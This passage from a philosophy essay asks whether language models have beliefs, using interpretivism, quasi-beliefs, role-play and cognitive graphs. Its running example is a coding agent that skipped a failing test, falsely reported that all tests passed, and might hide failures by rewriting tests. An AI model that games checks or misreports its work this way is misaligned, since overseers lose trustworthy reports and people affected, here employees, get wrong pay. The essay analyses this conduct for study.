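Cappelen and Dever claim that good answers are strong evidence of beliefs, not that having beliefs consists in giving good answers. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. Philosophers have imagined mindless systems that talk exactly as we do, but these examples show only that the evidence could mislead us. Cappelen and Dever also reject the complaint that a language model is "just" a text predictor. A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but it is also a work of art. Millière and Buckner (2026),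 in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for confusing what training rewards with all that a model can do.

Teachers set exams because correct answers are evidence of knowledge, and Cappelen and Dever argue that it is special pleading to refuse the same inference for a machine that answers questions. But the inference requires more care with machines, because we know from long experience which abilities go together in people, and some of these occur separately in language models. The model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome is one example. We therefore have to check that two abilities go together in language models before we infer one from the other.

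In the 1960s, users credited a very simple chatbot called ELIZA with understanding them. Cappelen and Dever start their argument from the claim that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with current models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) doubt this claim in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, arguing that better performance may only make the same illusion stronger. They are right that a lasting impression proves nothing by itself, but a model's success at unfamiliar tasks is better evidence than a user's impression of it.

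Even if the argument works, Ben can't learn what he wants to know from it. It implies that the agent told him something and had some goal in doing so, but that goal might have been to mislead him, or merely to end the report with the usual kind of sentence.

### A new name for Robespierre

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having any thoughts of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, try to make this comparison work before criticising it. A photocopied page can refer to Shakespeare because its author did, even if nobody meant to copy it. But language models also write sentences nobody has written before, so anyone who holds the library view has to explain how these sentences can mean anything.

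Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name gets its meaning from people who have written about Plato, and the other words get theirs from the original sentence. They think language models do something similar in a more complicated way. A model trained on intelligible text reliably produces intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish. This distinguishes its sentences from marks in the sand that the wind happens to shape like words.

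Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for that person, and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody had ever called him that, the model couldn't have copied the reference from anyone.

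Defenders of the library view can look for human intentions elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places and find a problem with each:

| Whose intentions might give the name its meaning | Problem |
|---|---|
| The people who rated the model's answers in training | Models without this training can probably invent names too |
| The model's designers | They may have built it for something other than writing, such as measuring how probable a sentence is |
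| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process could have produced the same prompt |
| The reader | Readers can also find meaning in marks made by the wind |

They think the reader is the most promising of these. On a more careful version, text has whatever meaning would give its readers the most knowledge, which excludes the marks in the sand. But if a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before it rains, people could learn about the weather from the frogs, even though the frogs wouldn't be using an English word.

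If the model has beliefs and intentions, "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre simply because the model intended to use the new name for him. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count invented names as some evidence that language models have such states. The evidence isn't strong, because a defender of the library view could deny that the name refers to anyone until a reader works out whom the description fits. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply, though it means denying that some apparently meaningful text has a meaning. A language model could then still be like a library in nearly everything it writes.

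Lederman and Mahowald's broader case relies on interpretivism. They require an attribution of beliefs and desires to give accurate enough predictions, in a wide range of circumstances, without too much work. If someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will probably say that Lu teaches, does research and reads French. Anyone can predict these answers by supposing that the model believes what it has been told about Lu. The model's weights also explain the answers, but they consist of billions of numbers, and nobody could work out the answers from those.

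In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) tried something similar with questions about Balzac. ChatGPT said that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and when Frankish asked whether Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. Knowing that engineers designed the program for conversation would let us predict a sensible reply, but not this particular one. Frankish nevertheless concludes that language models have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action. An interpretivist therefore needn't agree with Cappelen and Dever that language models have minds like ours.

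### How much a belief requires

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita (2026) objects that interpretivism attributes mental states to too many things. We can explain a robot vacuum's movements by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but he thinks this doesn't describe what is really happening. Words such as "know" and "believe" normally refer to states of living things with brains. In his view, using them for software suggests that it has the same kind of states.

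An interpretivist can reply that she doesn't mean that. As Lederman and Mahowald point out, many philosophical views allow spiders and fish to have beliefs, and people who accept those views don't expect superintelligent fish. DeVita's objection is mainly about what listeners will infer, so it bears more on how we should talk than on whether the attributions are true.

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues defend a compromise under which people may attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models unless there is a good reason not to, because we can understand these states without assuming much about what lies behind them. They advise more caution about consciousness. On this view, Ben can say that the agent knew the test had failed without implying that it felt guilty.

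One reason against attributing beliefs and desires to language models is that their abilities often break down when a task changes slightly. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that she has memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Language models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", which don't give them direct access to its letters. Similarly, many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark say two, although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that they can't understand questions. This reply works only where someone can explain the particular failure.

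A more serious difficulty is that some accounts of belief are demanding. Schwitzgebel's list of the dispositions that make up a belief includes dispositions to have certain conscious experiences. On his view, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, a system with all the other dispositions but no experiences would be a borderline case of belief. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) makes room for such cases by treating belief as a matter of degree in several respects. Ben's agent might then be much like a person in using the test result to decide what to do, but very unlike one in losing the result when the session ends. This description seems more informative than a yes or no, but someone would still have to say which respects matter and how to measure them.

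### Quasi-beliefs and characters

Chalmers has proposed a term that leaves open whether machines have real beliefs. A system has at least a "quasi-belief" if treating it as believing something lets us make sense of its behaviour and predict it. Quasi-beliefs may turn out not to be beliefs, but they can help explain behaviour in some of the same ways. DeVita objects that such explanations are psychological in name only and could miss whatever rich states the system really has. But the prediction that an agent with a quasi-desire to hide failures will hide the next one is as definite as it would be without the "quasi", and the prefix doesn't stop anyone from studying the system's internal states. A more practical problem is that people who use the term all day will probably drop the prefix.

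Others compare talk about a chatbot's beliefs to talk about fiction. A theatregoer can say that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer without thinking that Hamlet exists. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has similarly recommended thinking of chatbots as playing characters. On this view, Ben can say that the agent hid the failed test, just as he could say it of a character in a film.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* uses "ironic" for attributions that people don't mean literally, and argues that few people can keep up this attitude towards products built to seem human. In a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. The paper also objects that role-play usually requires someone to play the role. An actor playing Hamlet has his own beliefs, including that he isn't a Danish prince, so if a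 model plays a character, we can ask what the model itself believes. A defender of the role-play view could say that the network just produces the words a character would produce, without believing anything. This is consistent, but it makes "playing a role" itself a comparison, and we still need to explain how the network stays in character.

Unlike a character in a play, whose actions have effects only within the play, Ben's agent changed a real program. Even if it was only playing a careless contractor, some of the company's new employees will get the wrong pay.

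### Which thing would have the belief

When Ben says that "the agent" knew about the failed test, he could mean several things. One is the network, whose weights can serve thousands of sessions at once. Only one of those sessions contains the result of Ben's test, and the weights didn't change when the test failed. They may have given the agent a tendency to hide failures, but they don't contain the information that this test failed.

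The session is a better candidate, because the result is in the text the model is working from. Frankish assumes the believer is a physical copy of the model running on a computer, since the model in the abstract can't cause anything. But he allows that there might be a case for choosing the activity of that copy in one session, which is smaller and shorter-lived.

Ben might also mean the character portrayed in the messages, a helpful assistant who ran every test and found that they all passed. That character believes there were no failures, but the session that produced the character contains a record of one. We can't settle whether "it" was sincere without saying which of them we mean.

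The choice also affects what Ben and Anna can predict. To predict the agent's next message, Ben should consider what is in the session. If Anna plans to use the same model tomorrow, she needs to know why it skipped the test. If the tendency to skip tests comes from the weights, she should check her own tests carefully. If it skipped the test because Ben said everything had to pass by five o'clock, she may only need to avoid giving a similar instruction.

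### Doing without beliefs

Engineers could stop talking about beliefs and describe only mechanisms. Such descriptions can be very informative. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, which made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. The researchers did not need to attribute beliefs about verbs to the model to discover this.

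Nobody can yet work out from its billions of weights what Ben's agent will say if he asks about skipped tests. He could run a copy of the session several times and see what it says, which requires no psychology, but this gives him the answer for only one situation at a time. To choose which situations to try, he needs some idea of what the agent might be doing, and the idea that it is hiding something is a useful guide.

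In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) suggests using the same test for people and software, which is whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat them as agents. Much less depends on how we describe software than on how we describe people. According to List, if we stopped treating people as agents who make choices, we would have to explain what they do as we explain the spread of heat or the motion of the planets, and most of law, history and economics would need rewriting.

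DeVita wants a vocabulary between mechanism and psychology, and proposes diagrams called cognitive graphs. In the simplest graph, one arrow runs from a query to a store of information, and another runs from the store to an output. To represent something like a belief, he adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. For something like a desire, he adds a ranking of the possible outputs relative to some goal, and the system returns the top one. In Ben's case, the store contains a failed test, but the ranking puts "all tests pass" first. To predict anything new from this, Ben must find out which kinds of messages rank highest, such as short ones or ones he will accept. That is very close to asking what the agent wants, though the diagram has the advantage of not suggesting that the agent has feelings.

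Cappelen and Dever raise the possibility that language models also think about things that we don't and perhaps can't think about, or have states that resemble belief but differ from it in kind. In a mild case, one state in the agent might become active when a test fails, when a file is missing and when a user sounds annoyed, but not when a test fails in someone else's part of the program. English has no word for what these situations have in common. "It believes the test failed" would work well for Ben and badly elsewhere, so researchers would do better to invent a new term. If no human could grasp the state's content, a new term would help less, because nobody could tell what to expect from an agent in that state. We might still notice that all our own terms kept failing. Roden thinks hyperplastic agents would leave us in roughly this position.

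### The skipped test in different vocabularies

Ben thinks the agent knew about the failure and wanted to hide it. But perhaps it wrongly took the test to be out of date, or perhaps it ends every report by saying that all the tests pass, whatever the results. He can compare these explanations by changing the situation:

| | Ben says in advance that he will see a list of skipped tests | Ben asks afterwards whether it skipped anything | Ben says in advance that failures are fine if the agent reports them |
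|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to hide the failure | It stops skipping tests, or finds another way to make this one seem to pass | It denies it or gives a vague answer | It reports the failure |
| It thinks the test is out of date | It skips the test as before | It says yes and explains why | It may mention the test, but as out of date |
| It always ends reports this way | It skips the test as before | It may well say yes | It still writes that all the tests pass |

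Each explanation either attributes a few beliefs and desires to the agent or attributes none, and Ben can use the explanations together to decide what to try. No single result would be decisive, because beliefs and desires affect behavior in combination (holism). For example, an agent that wanted to hide the failure might not trust Ben's promise that failures are fine.

The other vocabularies give different descriptions of the same event:

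| Vocabulary | What happened | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | It knew the test had failed and wanted Ben to think otherwise | If it can't skip tests, it will look for another way to hide failures |
| Quasi-beliefs | It quasi-knew this and quasi-wanted that | The same |
| Role-play | It played a contractor who cuts corners | It will cut other corners, and stop if its instructions give it a different part |
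| Cognitive graphs | Its store of information contained a failure, but its ranking put "all tests pass" first | Nothing new until someone says what the ranking favours |
| Mechanism | Activations that registered the failure led it to skip the test | If researchers remove those activations, it will stop skipping the test |
| Unfamiliar content | A state with no English name led it to skip the test | It will do similar things in situations that seem unrelated to us |

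Some of these descriptions could be true together. An agent might hide failures because it is playing a contractor who hides failures. The role-play description then adds a prediction that Ben's doesn't make, that the agent may also exaggerate how much faster the program runs. If it does, that is some evidence that it is playing a contractor. Researchers can learn which part of the model to change only from the mechanistic description. But unless they also think of the agent as hiding failures, they might not check whether it has found another way to hide them.

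Representationalists and interpretivists could expect the same behaviour and still disagree, as with the chess program's early queen moves. If researchers found that no state in the agent registered the failure when it wrote to Ben, a representationalist would have to withdraw the claim that the agent knew about the failure. An interpretivist could keep the claim, though she should wonder how long the pattern of behaviour will last without an internal state to sustain it.

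### What each mistake costs

People who attribute too much to software may trust it too much or become attached to it. Freire and colleagues list 21 concerns about describing AI in human terms and sort them into risks to knowledge, emotions, human agency, moral norms, and society and its institutions. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, some cases of psychosis, suicide and attempted murder have involved users who thought they were talking to something with a mind, and this belief often triggered the crisis or made it worse.

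Ben runs a smaller risk. If he thinks of the agent as a dishonest colleague, he may scold it and expect it to be more careful next week. But if the agent keeps no memory of the session, it will have no record of the scolding.

Attributing too few beliefs and desires to artificial systems can also cause problems. If nobody may say that software hides things, Ben might report that the agent "produced an incorrect status message". An engineer could then correct the message without checking whether the agent now hides failures by rewriting the tests. If agents do have desires, there may also be a moral problem. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, things could go better or worse for agents like those in Smallville.

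Freire and colleagues offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence, but whose aims and limits come from people. The term allows engineers to say that the agent pursued a goal, while leaving responsibility with whoever built and used it. The term doesn't quite cover hiding something, which depends on what someone else will believe. Engineers can describe hiding without mental terms, though at greater length, by saying that the agent's reports contradict its records when the user can't see the records and match them when he can. This description is easy to test, but it covers only reports and records, whereas anyone who hears that the agent hides failures will also think to check the tests.

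How people should describe artificial systems depends partly on who is listening. Engineers who know that an agent may keep no memory of a session can say that it "knew" and "hid" something without misleading each other much. But a companion app that tells a lonely user "I missed you" can lead him to believe it has feelings, though his conversations with it are very poor evidence of them. The company that sells the app chose to make it talk this way and could change it.
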